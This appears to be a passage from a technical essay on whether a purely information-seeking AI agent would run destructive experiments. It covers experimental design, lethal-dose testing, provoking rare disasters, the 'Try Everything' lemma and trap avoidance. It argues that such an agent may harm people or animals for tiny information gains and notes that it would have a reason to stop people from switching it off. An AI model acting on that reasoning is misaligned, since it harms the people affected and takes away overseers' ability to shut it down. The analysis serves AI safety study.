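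A researcher who can randomise many variables at once needs far fewer experiments than one who randomises them one at a time. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, put the number at log₂(N) + 1, which for 1,024 variables is 11 experiments instead of 1,023. An experiment reveals the direction of cause between two variables only if it randomises one and leaves the other free. With eight variables, the researcher can number them in binary from 000 to 111, then randomise those with a 1 in the first place in the first experiment, the second place in the second, and the third place in the third. Any two numbers differ in at least one place, so these three experiments test every pair. In the fourth, the researcher only watches, which checks the connections of variable 111, since it was randomised in all three earlier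 experiments.

Each of these experiments randomises half of the variables. Randomising more than half tests fewer causal relationships. With eight variables, an experiment on four tests the direction of cause in 16 of the 28 pairs, an experiment on seven tests 7 pairs, and an experiment on all eight tests none, because the researcher has overridden every connection. *Causal Discovery by Interventions via Integer Programming* (2024) uses this result to exclude experiments on more than half of the variables. So an agent that wants to know how a system's parts affect each other has to leave much of the system running.

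Intervening on fewer variables at a time means running more experiments. If the researcher can randomise at most 32 of the 1,024 variables at a time, the number of experiments needed in the worst case rises from 11 to 111. An agent in a hurry would therefore prefer to disturb 512 variables at once, though a patient one could accept the extra experiments.

Randomising is drastic in one sense, since it cuts a variable off from all its normal causes. Eberhardt and Scheines's *Interventions and Causal Inference* compares such "hard" interventions with "soft" ones, which influence a variable but leave its other causes in place. In a study of how income affects health, a hard intervention would assign people incomes at random, which would be very expensive and leave some of them with too little to live on. A soft intervention would add $10,000 a year to whatever they already earn.

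Soft interventions require the same N − 1 experiments as hard ones if the researcher makes only one intervention per experiment. But a single experiment is enough for any number of variables if the researcher makes many soft interventions at once, because they don't destroy the connections the researcher is trying to find. Measured by the number of experiments needed, the milder method is therefore more informative.

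Soft interventions have drawbacks that the number of experiments doesn't reflect. They need more data per experiment, and they leave the influence of unrecorded common causes in place. Eberhardt and Scheines give an example of two systems that researchers can't distinguish with soft interventions for this reason. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) explains that soft interventions are good for finding out what affects what but less useful for measuring how large the effects are. Eberhardt and Scheines conclude that neither type of intervention is, in general, a stronger source of knowledge than the other.

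Most of these results assume that the researcher has recorded every common cause, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. *Single-intervention Experiments and Causal Discovery* (Pepinsky, 2014) discusses Frederick Eberhardt's finding that, without further assumptions about how the variables influence each other, experiments on one variable at a time can't always identify the causal structure. The alternative is a large set of experiments that each control many variables at once. If the variables were people's diets, incomes, jobs and sleep, such experiments would control much of the participants' lives, even if no single setting harmed them. This gives an agent that wants to understand a society a stronger reason to intervene drastically than anything in the lamp example.

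### What a stronger intervention adds

A knowledge-seeker wants to know whether X affects Y and how large the effect is. The strength of the intervention matters for measuring the size of the effect.

Take a spring that stretches in proportion to the force on it. The agent pulls with strength $x$ and measures the stretch, which is $\theta x$ plus some random error from the ruler. It wants to know $\theta$, the stretch per unit of force. If its prior belief about $\theta$ and the error both follow bell curves, then $n$ trials at strength $x$ yield

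$$\mathrm{IG}=\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+n\,x^2s^2\right)$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the agent's prior belief divided by the variance of the error. The formula follows from two facts. The trials shrink the variance of the agent's belief by a factor of $1+nx^2s^2$, and the entropy of a bell curve falls by half a bit each time its variance halves.

The table gives the gain in bits when $s=1$.

| Number of trials | Strength 1 | Strength 10 | Strong pulls teach |
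|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.33 | 6.7 times as much |
| 10 | 1.73 | 4.98 | 2.9 times as much |
| 100 | 3.33 | 6.64 | 2.0 times as much |
| 10,000 | 6.64 | 9.97 | 1.5 times as much |

In a single trial, the agent learns far more from the strong pull. But the formula depends on strength and number of trials only through the product $nx^2$, so the agent learns exactly as much from a hundred gentle pulls as from one pull ten times as strong. However many trials it runs, making all of them ten times as strong adds at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, for each unknown quantity, which is the information in one more decimal place. For example, the agent might learn that $\theta$ is about 2.41 instead of about 2.4.

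Replacing one strong intervention with many weak ones often does less harm to the thing under study, because many kinds of harm occur only above a threshold. A hundred jumps from one metre leave most people with sore knees, while a single fall from ten metres may kill them. If the response to the impact were linear, an experimenter would learn as much from the hundred jumps as from the single fall.

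However, the agent can run a hundred strong trials instead of just one. The formula rises with $x$ for every value of $n$, so although many gentle trials teach enough for most purposes, the same number of stronger trials always teaches more.

### Why the best design is at the edge of the permitted range

Statisticians reached this conclusion long before anyone applied it to artificial agents. In 1956 Dennis Lindley introduced a measure of the information an experiment provides, for when the aim is to learn about the world rather than reach a decision. His measure is the expected information gain of an action, so a scientist who uses it to design an experiment acts as a knowledge-seeking agent while doing so.

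Chaloner and Verdinelli's 1995 review, *Bayesian Experimental Design*, works out which experiments best serve this goal in many standard situations. The simplest is a straight-line relationship whose height and slope are both unknown. If the researcher knows little beforehand and can choose any setting within some range, the most informative design takes half of the measurements at each end of the range, because random error tilts the estimated line less when its ends are further apart.

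Measuring at extreme settings has a limited advantage. Suppose the settings run from 0 to 10. Spreading the measurements evenly over the eleven whole numbers gives the slope estimate 2.5 times the variance it would have if they were all at the two ends. With plenty of data, measuring only at the ends therefore gives 0.66 bits more information about the slope.

Such a design also depends on the researcher being sure that the relationship is a straight line. Chaloner and Verdinelli point out that a design with very few different settings gives no opportunity to check the model. An agent that thought the relationship might be curved would take some measurements in the middle of the range, but it would still measure at the ends, because a curve can change unexpectedly there.

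In Chaloner and Verdinelli's account, the range is the set of options available to the experimenter, and the mathematics doesn't determine it. *Interventions, Where and How?* (2022) describes a method for choosing which variable to intervene on and the most informative value to give it within fixed limits. The paper suggests that a user might set these limits to restrict the dose of a drug. If someone widened them, the method would search the whole of the wider range. In the straight-line case, the best design would move out to the new edge.

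To control a chemical plant automatically, engineers need a model of how it responds when a valve opens further or a heater runs hotter. They build the model by adjusting the valves and heaters and recording what happens, which they call identification. Large adjustments give the clearest data, but they spoil the product, wear out equipment and can push a reactor out of its safe operating range. So engineers developed "plant-friendly" identification, in which they limit how far and how fast each input may move, how far the output may drift and how long the test may last, then look for the most informative test within those limits. The limits reflect what the plant's operators care about and wouldn't follow from seeking information alone.

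Statisticians have a version of the same idea. Chaloner and Verdinelli describe a goal that Verdinelli and Joseph Kadane proposed in 1992 for experiments whose results, such as the size of a harvest, matter in themselves. The goal is a weighted sum of the expected total output and the expected information. A knowledge-seeking agent is the case where the weight on output is zero.

Giving even a small weight to something besides knowledge can greatly change what the agent does, because information grows only with the logarithm of strength while harm usually grows faster. Suppose the agent pulls the spring once, with $s=1$, and incurs a penalty worth 0.01 bits per unit of $x^2$. Its best strength is then about 8.4. With a penalty of 0.1 bits it is about 2.5, and above 0.72 bits the agent does not pull at all. With no penalty there is no best strength, and the agent pulls as hard as it can.

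### When the extreme teaches little

The formula has limits, because a real spring stretches in proportion to the force only up to a point. Beyond that it deforms and then snaps, and a harder pull gives no information about how far it used to stretch per unit of force. In most systems, the response similarly levels off or reaches a maximum, after which stronger interventions all produce the same result.

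Experiments with yes-or-no outcomes show most clearly that a stronger intervention doesn't always teach more. Suppose an agent tests how poisonous a substance is by giving each animal a dose and recording whether it dies. Toxicologists summarise the answer as the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals. The agent could have predicted that every animal would survive a tiny dose and die from a huge one, so neither result helps it find the LD50. Chaloner and Verdinelli contrast this with the straight line and note that giving every animal one of the two extreme doses would be very inefficient.

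Researchers usually describe how the chance of death changes with dose by an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. If the agent already has a rough idea of the LD50, the dose that kills half of the subjects, the information it expects from one more animal is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the animal dies. This product is largest at $p=0.5$, where it is 0.25. At a dose that kills 1 per cent it is 0.0099, so the LD50 is about 25 times as informative per animal. With the probit curve, another common choice, the ratio is about 9. On either curve, the LD50 itself is the most informative dose for estimating the LD50.

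The formula gives the same value for a dose that kills 99 per cent of the animals as for one that kills 1 per cent, so a knowledge-seeking agent would be indifferent between them.

An experimenter who cared about the animals would prefer the 1 per cent dose, which halves the expected number of deaths for the same information. Testing one animal at the half-lethal dose causes an average of half a death, while testing about 25 animals at the 1 per cent dose causes an average of a quarter of a death. But the lower dose requires far more time or space, as well as more animals. An agent that counted only information would use the half-lethal dose whenever animals or time were limited.

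Chaloner and Verdinelli examine a real example from a University of Minnesota laboratory, which tested the strength of batches of a drug by giving it to mice. Each test used 60 mice, ten at each of six equally spaced doses from 2.5 to 5.0, and the staff counted the survivors after a week. At the highest doses, 80 or 90 per cent of the mice typically died. Across 54 tests of one drug, the estimated LD50, the dose that kills half the mice, ranged from 3.2 to 4.2.

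Chaloner and Verdinelli then compared this design with the best possible one. They also tried dropping the highest dose, and then the lowest as well, dividing the 60 mice equally among the remaining doses. The table gives the expected variance of the estimated LD50 as a multiple of the lowest achievable value. The "precise" prior concentrates on the middle of the range found in the 54 tests, and the "vague" prior spreads evenly over it.

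| Doses used | Precise prior | Vague prior |
|---|---|---|
| Six, from 2.5 to 5.0 | 1.52 | 1.13 |
| Five, from 2.5 to 4.5 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| Four, from 3.0 to 4.5 | 1.13 | 1.08 |

Dropping the highest dose improves the test under both priors, so the most lethal dose was a poor use of mice in this laboratory. The best doses lie closer together when the researchers know more in advance. An agent that learned as it went would therefore move away from doses that kill nearly all or hardly any of the mice and settle near the dose that kills half.

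Patience could help here as well. The laboratory could in principle have chosen each mouse's dose using all the earlier results, and so needed fewer mice for the same precision. But each result took a week, so the seven-day test would have taken many months, which Chaloner and Verdinelli give as one reason a laboratory would not work this way. An agent with a long horizon might accept the delay, although it would only use this method if mice were scarce.

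Saturation thus rules out only interventions stronger than the agent's question requires, and some questions can be answered only by destroying the thing being studied. A very strong pull is useless for measuring how a spring stretches, but the agent has to break the spring to find out how much force breaks it. A pure knowledge-seeker wants to know how things respond to interventions of every strength, including those that destroy them.

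### How strong the preference is

These results concern the extra information that the agent gets from doing harm, which is the left-hand side of the inequality comparing a harmful experiment with a harmless one. That extra is often modest. When the agent is working out which of two lamps controls the other, jogging the switch for a hundred trials gives it about 0.03 bits less than switching it firmly, and this difference falls towards zero as the trials continue. For a measured quantity such as the stretch of a spring, an intervention ten times as strong keeps its advantage, but the advantage stays below 3.3 bits and becomes a shrinking share of what the agent knows.

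The agent's preference for drastic experiments is much stronger when a short horizon, a deadline or a shortage of subjects limits how many experiments it can run. With only one pull on the spring, it learns 6.7 times as much from the strong pull as from the gentle one. With only one animal, it learns 25 times as much about the LD50 from the half-lethal dose as from a nearly harmless one.

A maximiser will choose the better option even when the advantage is small. Suppose the agent has time for a million pulls and plans to make all of them gentle. Replacing one with a pull of strength 10 would raise the total information it expects to gain by about 0.00007 bits. If the strong pull would injure someone, a human researcher would consider that gain worthless. The agent would make the strong pull anyway, because its goal counts the extra information and gives no weight to the injury.

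A real system can't calculate its prospects to the fifth decimal place, so its errors would hide such tiny differences. This makes its choices less consistent but not much safer, because when two experiments look equally good to it, it has no reason to pick the harmless one.

But a small advantage is also easy to outweigh. If the strong pull would reduce the agent's later learning by even 0.0001 bits, the agent would keep all million pulls gentle. So an agent with plenty of time gains little by doing harm, and whether it does harm depends on whether the harm would reduce its later learning.

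## Provoking rare events

A patient agent can often replace one drastic test with many gentle ones, but some events, such as a dam bursting, have no gentle version. An agent that wants to know what happens when a dam bursts can either wait for one to burst or burst one itself.

### When a rare event is informative

A rare event is always surprising, but an information-seeking agent values only what it learns from the event. A royal flush in five-card poker occurs about once in 650,000 hands, so seeing one carries about 19 bits of surprise. An agent that is certain the game is fair learns nothing from it, while one that suspects the dealer of cheating may learn a lot.

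A rare event therefore has value to the information-seeking agent only if its hypotheses assign different probabilities to the event or to its consequences. Provoking the event mostly helps the agent learn about the consequences. Suppose the agent is sure what a flood would do to the valley, but thinks there is an equal chance that the dam either can never fail by itself or fails with probability 0.001 at each step. Watching the dam for 1,000 steps yields 0.43 bits of information on average. Blowing it up yields none, because both hypotheses predict that explosives would destroy it. The explosion would also prevent the agent from finding out whether the dam would have failed by itself, so an agent curious about how often dams fail has a reason to leave it intact.

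### Triggering the event or waiting for it

Now suppose the agent knows the chance but not the consequences. A valve in a chemical plant sticks with probability 0.001 at each step, and the agent thinks eight different consequences equally likely. That is 3 bits of uncertainty, and seeing the valve stick once would remove all of it. If the agent jams the valve, it gets the 3 bits at once. If it waits for $N$ steps, it expects

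$$3\,(1-0.999^{N})$$

bits, where the part in brackets is the chance that the valve has stuck by then.

| Horizon in steps | Chance that the valve sticks by itself | Bits expected from waiting | Extra bits from jamming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.29 | 2.71 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 2.9999 | 0.0001 |

With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent learns over ten times as much by jamming the valve as by waiting. With a horizon of 10,000, jamming the valve gains it almost nothing, but as with the spring, the agent will do it for even a tiny gain unless doing so reduces what it learns elsewhere. The formula also ignores that an early answer can help the agent choose its later experiments, which gives it a reason to hurry.

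The agent can shorten the wait by watching more valves. A thousand similar valves give it as much experience in ten steps as one valve gives in 10,000 steps. An agent with access to the records of many plants therefore has much less reason to sabotage one of them.

Waiting longer or keeping better records doesn't help an agent learn about events that would never happen by themselves. If an agent wants to know what a compound that nobody has made yet would do to a lake, it will never find out by waiting, but making the compound and pouring it in might give the full 3 bits. Testing it in a tank of lake water might provide part of the answer. But if the agent's hypotheses differ about something that can be observed only in a whole lake, a long horizon doesn't remove the incentive to pour it in.

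Engineers who need to know how a product wears out can also either wait for it to fail or make it fail sooner. A chip maker can't wait ten years for its chips to fail, so it runs a sample of them in an oven, a method called accelerated life testing. A standard formula relates temperature to the speed of the chemical reactions that cause wear. With typical values, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C, so 1,000 hours in the oven are equivalent to nearly nine years of use at 55 °C.

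The method works only if the heat speeds up the failure that would have happened anyway. If the oven is hot enough to melt the solder, the chips fail for a reason unrelated to normal use. Similarly, a valve that someone has jammed may not behave like one that has corroded. An agent that allowed for this difference would expect less than 3 bits of information from jamming the valve and would have some reason to wait for it to fail on its own.

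### The "Try Everything" lemma

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a much more general result about provoking events. The result concerns agents that seek reward but explore enough to learn the best way of getting it in any environment. Unlike much research on such agents, the paper doesn't assume that they can get from any state to any other, which would mean that no mistake is permanent.

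At each step their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1, and it gives less weight to rewards in the distant future. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the reward the agent can expect from now on if it follows $\pi$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ for this value in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, and $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ for the value of the best possible policy. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, with probability 1,

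$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

for every computable environment $\nu$. Whatever computable world it finds itself in, it ends up doing as well as anyone could from its current position. An agent in a trap can meet this standard easily, because nothing it could do there would be any better. *Weak* asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of the gap over time goes to zero.

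An event, in this theory, is any set of possible histories, so it can be anything that would show up in the agent's record of its actions and observations. The event is *accessible infinitely often* if there are

- a plan that a computer could carry out,
- a situation that a computer could recognise and that keeps recurring,
- a number of steps $k$, and
- a probability $\varepsilon$ greater than zero,

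such that following the plan for $k$ steps from that situation causes the event with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. If no such combination exists, the event *becomes inaccessible*. Roughly, the agent eventually runs out of recognisable opportunities to cause it.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that in the true environment no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever (the "No Heaven" assumption). The agent may still get the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't get it nearly all the time.

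Their "Try Everything" lemma states that, under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow any computable plan for any number of steps, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, and will do so infinitely often with probability 1.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent follows some plan nine times and then never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity. A second environment behaves exactly like the true one until the agent follows the plan for the tenth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the agent has to become optimal in it too. But the agent never makes the tenth attempt, so it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second environment, it keeps passing up a plan whose value is 1, while the No Heaven assumption keeps the value of what it does instead clearly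 below 1. The difference never shrinks to zero, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning works for any number of attempts.

### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

The main theorem follows from this. With probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. While the event stays accessible, the agent keeps following the plan that might cause it, and each attempt multiplies the chance that it still hasn't happened by at most $1-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, that chance is at most 0.00005 after 10,000 separate attempts, and with infinitely many attempts it is zero. The version for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker because it covers only opportunities that keep turning up in a fixed share of all steps.

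The paper's title comes from applying the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed". Cohen and colleagues don't define destruction, because the theorem holds for any definition. They suggest that a sceptical reader could count a history as destruction if, after looking at it, the reader would agree that the agent had been destroyed.

If the agent escapes destruction, destruction has become inaccessible to it, and Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated". A person or an autopilot with no way to destroy itself would have lost a great deal of ordinary power. Cohen and colleagues point out that mental hospitals recognise that even a pen gives people that capacity. The word "incapacitated" would be odd for a chess program, though, because it never had the power to destroy itself.

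One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually jumps, because it can't leave such a question unsettled.

Although the title is about the agent's own death, the theorem also applies to a reactor meltdown or the death of the last elephant, provided that the agent would observe it. This makes the theorem relevant to agents that provoke disasters, but it is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem. It sets no time limit, so the agent might take longer than the age of the universe to cause a particular disaster. It also doesn't predict whether the disaster will happen or become inaccessible, as a meltdown would if engineers dismantled the reactor.

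Leike had earlier written, following a suggestion from the philosopher Toby Ord, that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. He explains that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap because there might be treasure inside. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) restated the result in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* as a basic problem for any agent that has to learn an optimal policy in a general environment, and designed an agent that leaves exploration to trusted mentors.

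### Reward-seekers that explore out of curiosity

The theorem is about agents that want reward, but two of the agents it covers explore in the same way as the information-seeking agent.

Tor Lattimore and Hutter designed BayesExp, an agent that alternates between seeking information and seeking reward. It calculates how much it could learn within its horizon. If that amount is above a threshold, which falls over time, it seeks information for the whole horizon. Otherwise it seeks reward for one step and checks again. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

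*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which is strongly asymptotically optimal. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each being the plan that would teach it the most in that number of steps. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to start it, though it chooses long expeditions less often. It decides again at every step whether to continue.

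Both agents start with a finite amount to learn, so they explore less and less often, but they never stop permanently. For example, an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ will explore, on average, about 14 times in its first million steps and only about 28 times in its first trillion, but the total keeps growing without limit.

Exploring at random at this rate would not be enough to discover rare opportunities. If something can be learned only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ will, on average, explore at only one of those steps in its entire life. Cohen and colleagues use a similar case to explain why almost every known method of learning general environments relies on expected information gain. A curious agent can predict a rare opportunity and prepare for it, which helps it learn but also makes it better at provoking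 rare events.

Cohen and colleagues also ran both agents, and a third, asymptotically optimal agent, on a ten-by-ten grid. Each tile had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. All three agents explored until they fell into a trap. This illustrates that the theorem's outcome can happen quickly, but with so many traps and planning only six steps ahead, it is weak evidence of how soon a similar agent would fall into a trap in a safer world.

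### Why AIXI may stop exploring

AIXI, the ideal reward-seeker, is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward, and Cohen and colleagues give a simple example of how it can stop exploring.

The agent has two buttons. The safe one always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky one either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the risky button never giving a reward, 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and the remaining 1/4 to later starting steps, with less for each later step. It weights the reward at each step 0.9 times as much as the reward at the step before.

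If the agent presses the safe button forever, the value is 0.5. Suppose it tries the risky button once at the start. With probability 1/4 the button pays, and the value is 1. Otherwise the agent loses one reward and goes back to the safe button, which gives $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. The average is

$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.45=0.5875$$

so exploring is worthwhile. Now suppose it presses the risky button at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting date up to then, and its belief in the dud rises to 102/103. The value of trying again is at most

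$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the button starts to pay at step 5,000, it will never know.

An information-seeking agent with the same buttons would instead keep pressing the risky one at every step until it paid. The agent treats payments as observations like any others, and every hypothesis predicts that the safe button pays 1/2, so pressing that button is worth zero bits. At step 101, the risky button has about a 1 in 10,600 chance of paying for the first time, so pressing it is worth about 0.0014 bits. The agent would press it just as often if each press also gave someone a painful but predictable electric shock. It would be less persistent in a richer world, where it had other things to learn.

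AIXI's restraint is unreliable because, as Ebtekar and Cohen note, its prior may lead it either away from traps or into them. Leike constructed a prior under which AIXI expects zero reward forever if it ever departs from a given policy. AIXI then follows that policy, even if it is mediocre, as long as it continues to expect a reasonable reward from doing so. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that giving AIXI a good exploration method can fix such failures. But if the fix makes AIXI asymptotically optimal, Cohen and colleagues' theorem also applies to it.

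A reward-seeker can also miss out on a lot of reward by being cautious. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that can either act and risk unlimited losses, or do nothing for a certain reward of zero. Plaut proves that when every situation is very unlike those the agent has learned to handle, it has no safe way to find out where acting would bring a positive reward. Doing nothing is then at least a reasonable choice for an agent that wants reward, but a knowledge-seeker would choose it only if it could learn more by waiting than by acting.

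### Whether the lemma extends to an agent with no reward

Cohen and colleagues' proof doesn't directly cover a pure knowledge-seeker, because it relies on the possibility that an untried plan leads to maximum reward. Orseau proved in 2011 that his reward-free agent becomes asymptotically optimal for certain horizons, but only at its own task of gaining knowledge, so their theorem still doesn't apply to it. Knowledge-seekers and reward-seekers are closely related, however. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats knowledge-seekers as versions of AIXI with a different utility function.

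A similar argument seems to work if information replaces reward, but this is an inference from the published results, not part of Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

If the agent has carried out a plan nine times, some computable environment matches the true one until the tenth attempt and then behaves differently. The agent can't distinguish the two environments by anything it observes before the tenth attempt, so the probability it assigns to one relative to the other doesn't change. A tenth attempt would distinguish them, so it is always worth at least some small, fixed amount of information. But the agent has only a finite amount to learn, so the value of everything else it could do should eventually fall below that amount. The agent then makes the tenth attempt, and the same reasoning applies to the eleventh.

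The argument holds only if the agent considers every computable environment possible, looks far enough ahead to include the plan, and does not put the attempt off forever. Its prior must also have finite entropy, because otherwise the agent may always have something better to learn. The standard prior, $2^{-K(\nu)}$, has infinite entropy, so Inq uses an adjusted version.

Even if the argument is right, the agent may not carry out a pointless and dangerous experiment for a very long time. Suppose it gives odds of a billion to one against anything new happening on the tenth attempt. It would then expect the attempt to yield about 0.00000003 bits of information, and would have no reason to make it while more informative experiments remained. It would start with experiments whose outcomes it is seriously unsure about, like the valve with eight possible consequences.

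The agent has a further reason to wait if the experiment would also trap it. Orseau and colleagues showed that the information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, but a deadline can change this. In *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration*, Loxley (2025) worked out how an agent should explore small worlds when its only aim is to learn how they work within a limited number of steps. One world is a four-by-four grid with an inescapable trap in the corner, where the agent can still learn what each of its four moves does.

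In a simpler world with two states and 20 steps, an agent that looked only one step ahead entered the trap on its first or second step, while one that planned for all 20 waited until the seventh. On the grid, with 200 steps, the planning agent stayed out of the trap for 185 steps, then entered it and studied it for the last 14. In a maze with three traps and 400 steps, it stayed out for 383 and then entered one, which left it unable to study the other two.

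Loxley tuned these policies in repeated simulations, so they in effect already accounted for where the traps were. A real explorer would not get to practice first. The timing still makes sense for any agent with a deadline. Entering the trap early would have prevented the agent from exploring the rest of the grid. By step 186 it had tried each of the other moves about three times, and the trap had become the best thing left to study.

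## Whether the goal protects what the agent studies

Loxley's agent put off entering the trap because it still had more to learn elsewhere, although safety wasn't part of its goal. A knowledge-seeking agent has a similar reason to spare anything it studies, since it can't learn anything more from something that no longer exists. How well this protects an animal, a person or a society depends on how much information the agent would lose, when it would lose it, and whether it could learn the same thing elsewhere.

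### Traps

Orseau and colleagues' 2013 proof that the information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps holds for any countable set of hypotheses, meaning one that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The hypotheses may leave outcomes partly to chance, and the agent may start with any prior over them. The agent avoids a trap because it would soon have nothing left to learn there. For example, if all its hypotheses predict that it would see only darkness forever, each further step is worth zero bits.

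Suppose the agent is in a library where it can learn 10 bits, next to a pit that it knows to be dark and inescapable. If it jumped in, it would learn nothing and lose the chance to learn those 10 bits, so it reads. Now replace the pit with a closed door. The agent thinks the door leads to an empty cupboard, but assigns a probability of 0.001 to the door leading to the pit. Finding out where the door leads would give the agent 0.011 bits on average.

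| Plan | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Never open the door | 10 bits |
| Open the door, then read if still free | 10.001 bits |
| Read everything, then open the door | 10.011 bits |

The agent reads first and opens the door at the end. It postpones the risk, but it still takes it.

The agent can also fall into a trap early if it doesn't know where the trap is. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains why no learning method can rule this out. Suppose there are two possible worlds, identical except that the left door leads to the library and the right door to the pit in one, and the reverse in the other. The agent can't tell which world it is in before it opens a door, so any rule that chooses the library in one world chooses the pit in the other. If an information-seeking agent thinks the two worlds equally likely, opening either door would teach it 1 bit and give it an even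 chance of reading the library's 10 bits. It expects to gain 6 bits on average by opening a door and none by staying outside, so it accepts a 50 per cent risk of never learning anything again.

The trap result is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' theorem that thorough explorers end up destroyed or unable to destroy themselves. The agent avoids traps it believes in when it has something better to learn elsewhere, but it doesn't avoid traps it has no idea of, and it eventually takes small risks. If it opens 5,000 doors that each have a 0.001 chance of hiding a pit, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of still being free, even though opening each one looked worthwhile at the time. The theorem has no time limit, so it can be true of an agent that is careful for a very long time.

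Other learning agents are vulnerable too. Researchers often judge an agent by its regret, which is the reward it has lost compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. Cohen and colleagues say it is well known that agents designed to keep regret low in worlds without traps will fall into traps if there are any.

Once the agent has nothing left to learn, it is indifferent between all its actions, so it no longer has a reason to avoid a pit it knows is a trap and may eventually jump in.

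The exact definition of the goal also matters. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, consider environments that may stop and send no more observations. In their example, an agent has two hypotheses and two actions, α and β. After α, the environment stops with probability 0.9; otherwise the agent finds out which hypothesis is true. After β, the environment stops with probability 0.5; otherwise the agent sees something that both hypotheses predicted. An entropy-seeking agent that uses these probabilities without adjusting them scores β at 0.5 bits and α at 0.43. It prefers β, which teaches it nothing, because the risk of the environment stopping makes a predictable observation look surprising.

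Leike and Hutter correct this by rescaling the probabilities of the observations so that they add up to 1. The agent then scores α at 1 bit and β at 0. But the rescaled score leaves out the risk that no observation will arrive. The agent would therefore prefer α to a perfectly safe action that scores 0.9 bits, even though α has only a one-in-ten chance of teaching it anything.

The trap result is about the agent's own learning. Killing a patient on an operating table doesn't trap the agent, because it can go on to study the next patient. The extinction of a species doesn't trap it either, as long as it can still study the rest of the world. Being switched off would trap it, so it has a reason to prevent people from doing that. The threat of being switched off might deter it from harming them, but the restraint would then come from whoever controlled the switch.

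### Making the world simple

Alexander describes a different danger in Astral Codex Ten, using the example of an AI that empties the solar system in order to know everything about it.

Laurent Orseau answered a similar objection in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. He says it is wrong to think of knowledge-seeking as learning to predict all possible futures. An agent with that goal might jump into a trap where it would see the same thing whatever it did, because its predictions would then be perfect. The knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to such a jump. Orseau's general reason, as with the delusion box, is that the agent learns nothing from finding what it put there itself.

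The agent can change what the world contains, but not which hypothesis is true. Each hypothesis includes what the agent would have seen if it had looked around before emptying the solar system. If the agent empties it first and then sees the emptiness it expected, its beliefs don't change, so it has learned nothing and can no longer find out what was there.

A small example shows which definitions of curiosity avoid this objection. Ten fair coins lie under a cloth, and the agent doesn't know which show heads. It can look at them, melt them without looking, or shake them thoroughly and then look.

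| What the agent wants | Look | Melt them down | Shake, then look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 10 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Surprise | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Little uncertainty about how things are now | 0 bits left | 0 bits left | 0 bits left |
| Correct predictions | 1 chance in 1,024 | Certain | 1 chance in 1,024 |

An information-seeking agent looks at the coins without shaking them first. Shaking them would destroy the only thing it could learn, their current arrangement, because every hypothesis predicts that the new arrangement will be random. An agent that seeks surprise would be just as willing to shake them.

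An agent that wants to be certain how things are now, as in Alexander's example, gets the same result from all three actions at first. But if anything might disturb the coins, it would have to keep checking them, so it does better in the long run to melt them. An agent that wants correct predictions melts the coins at once, just as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker blinds itself with the delusion box.

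Other plausible definitions have similar faults. An agent that wants to know the largest possible share of all facts can increase that share by reducing the number of facts. Alexander's AI that bans people from having children has this kind of goal.

A practical system might also earn a reward every time its beliefs changed. If it could delete its memories, it could collect the reward again by relearning what it had forgotten. The ideal agent can't do this because its beliefs depend on its entire history, which the theory assumes it never loses. Orseau says in the interview that robots may suffer amnesia, as people do, and that an agent would find it hard to notice changes to its memory.

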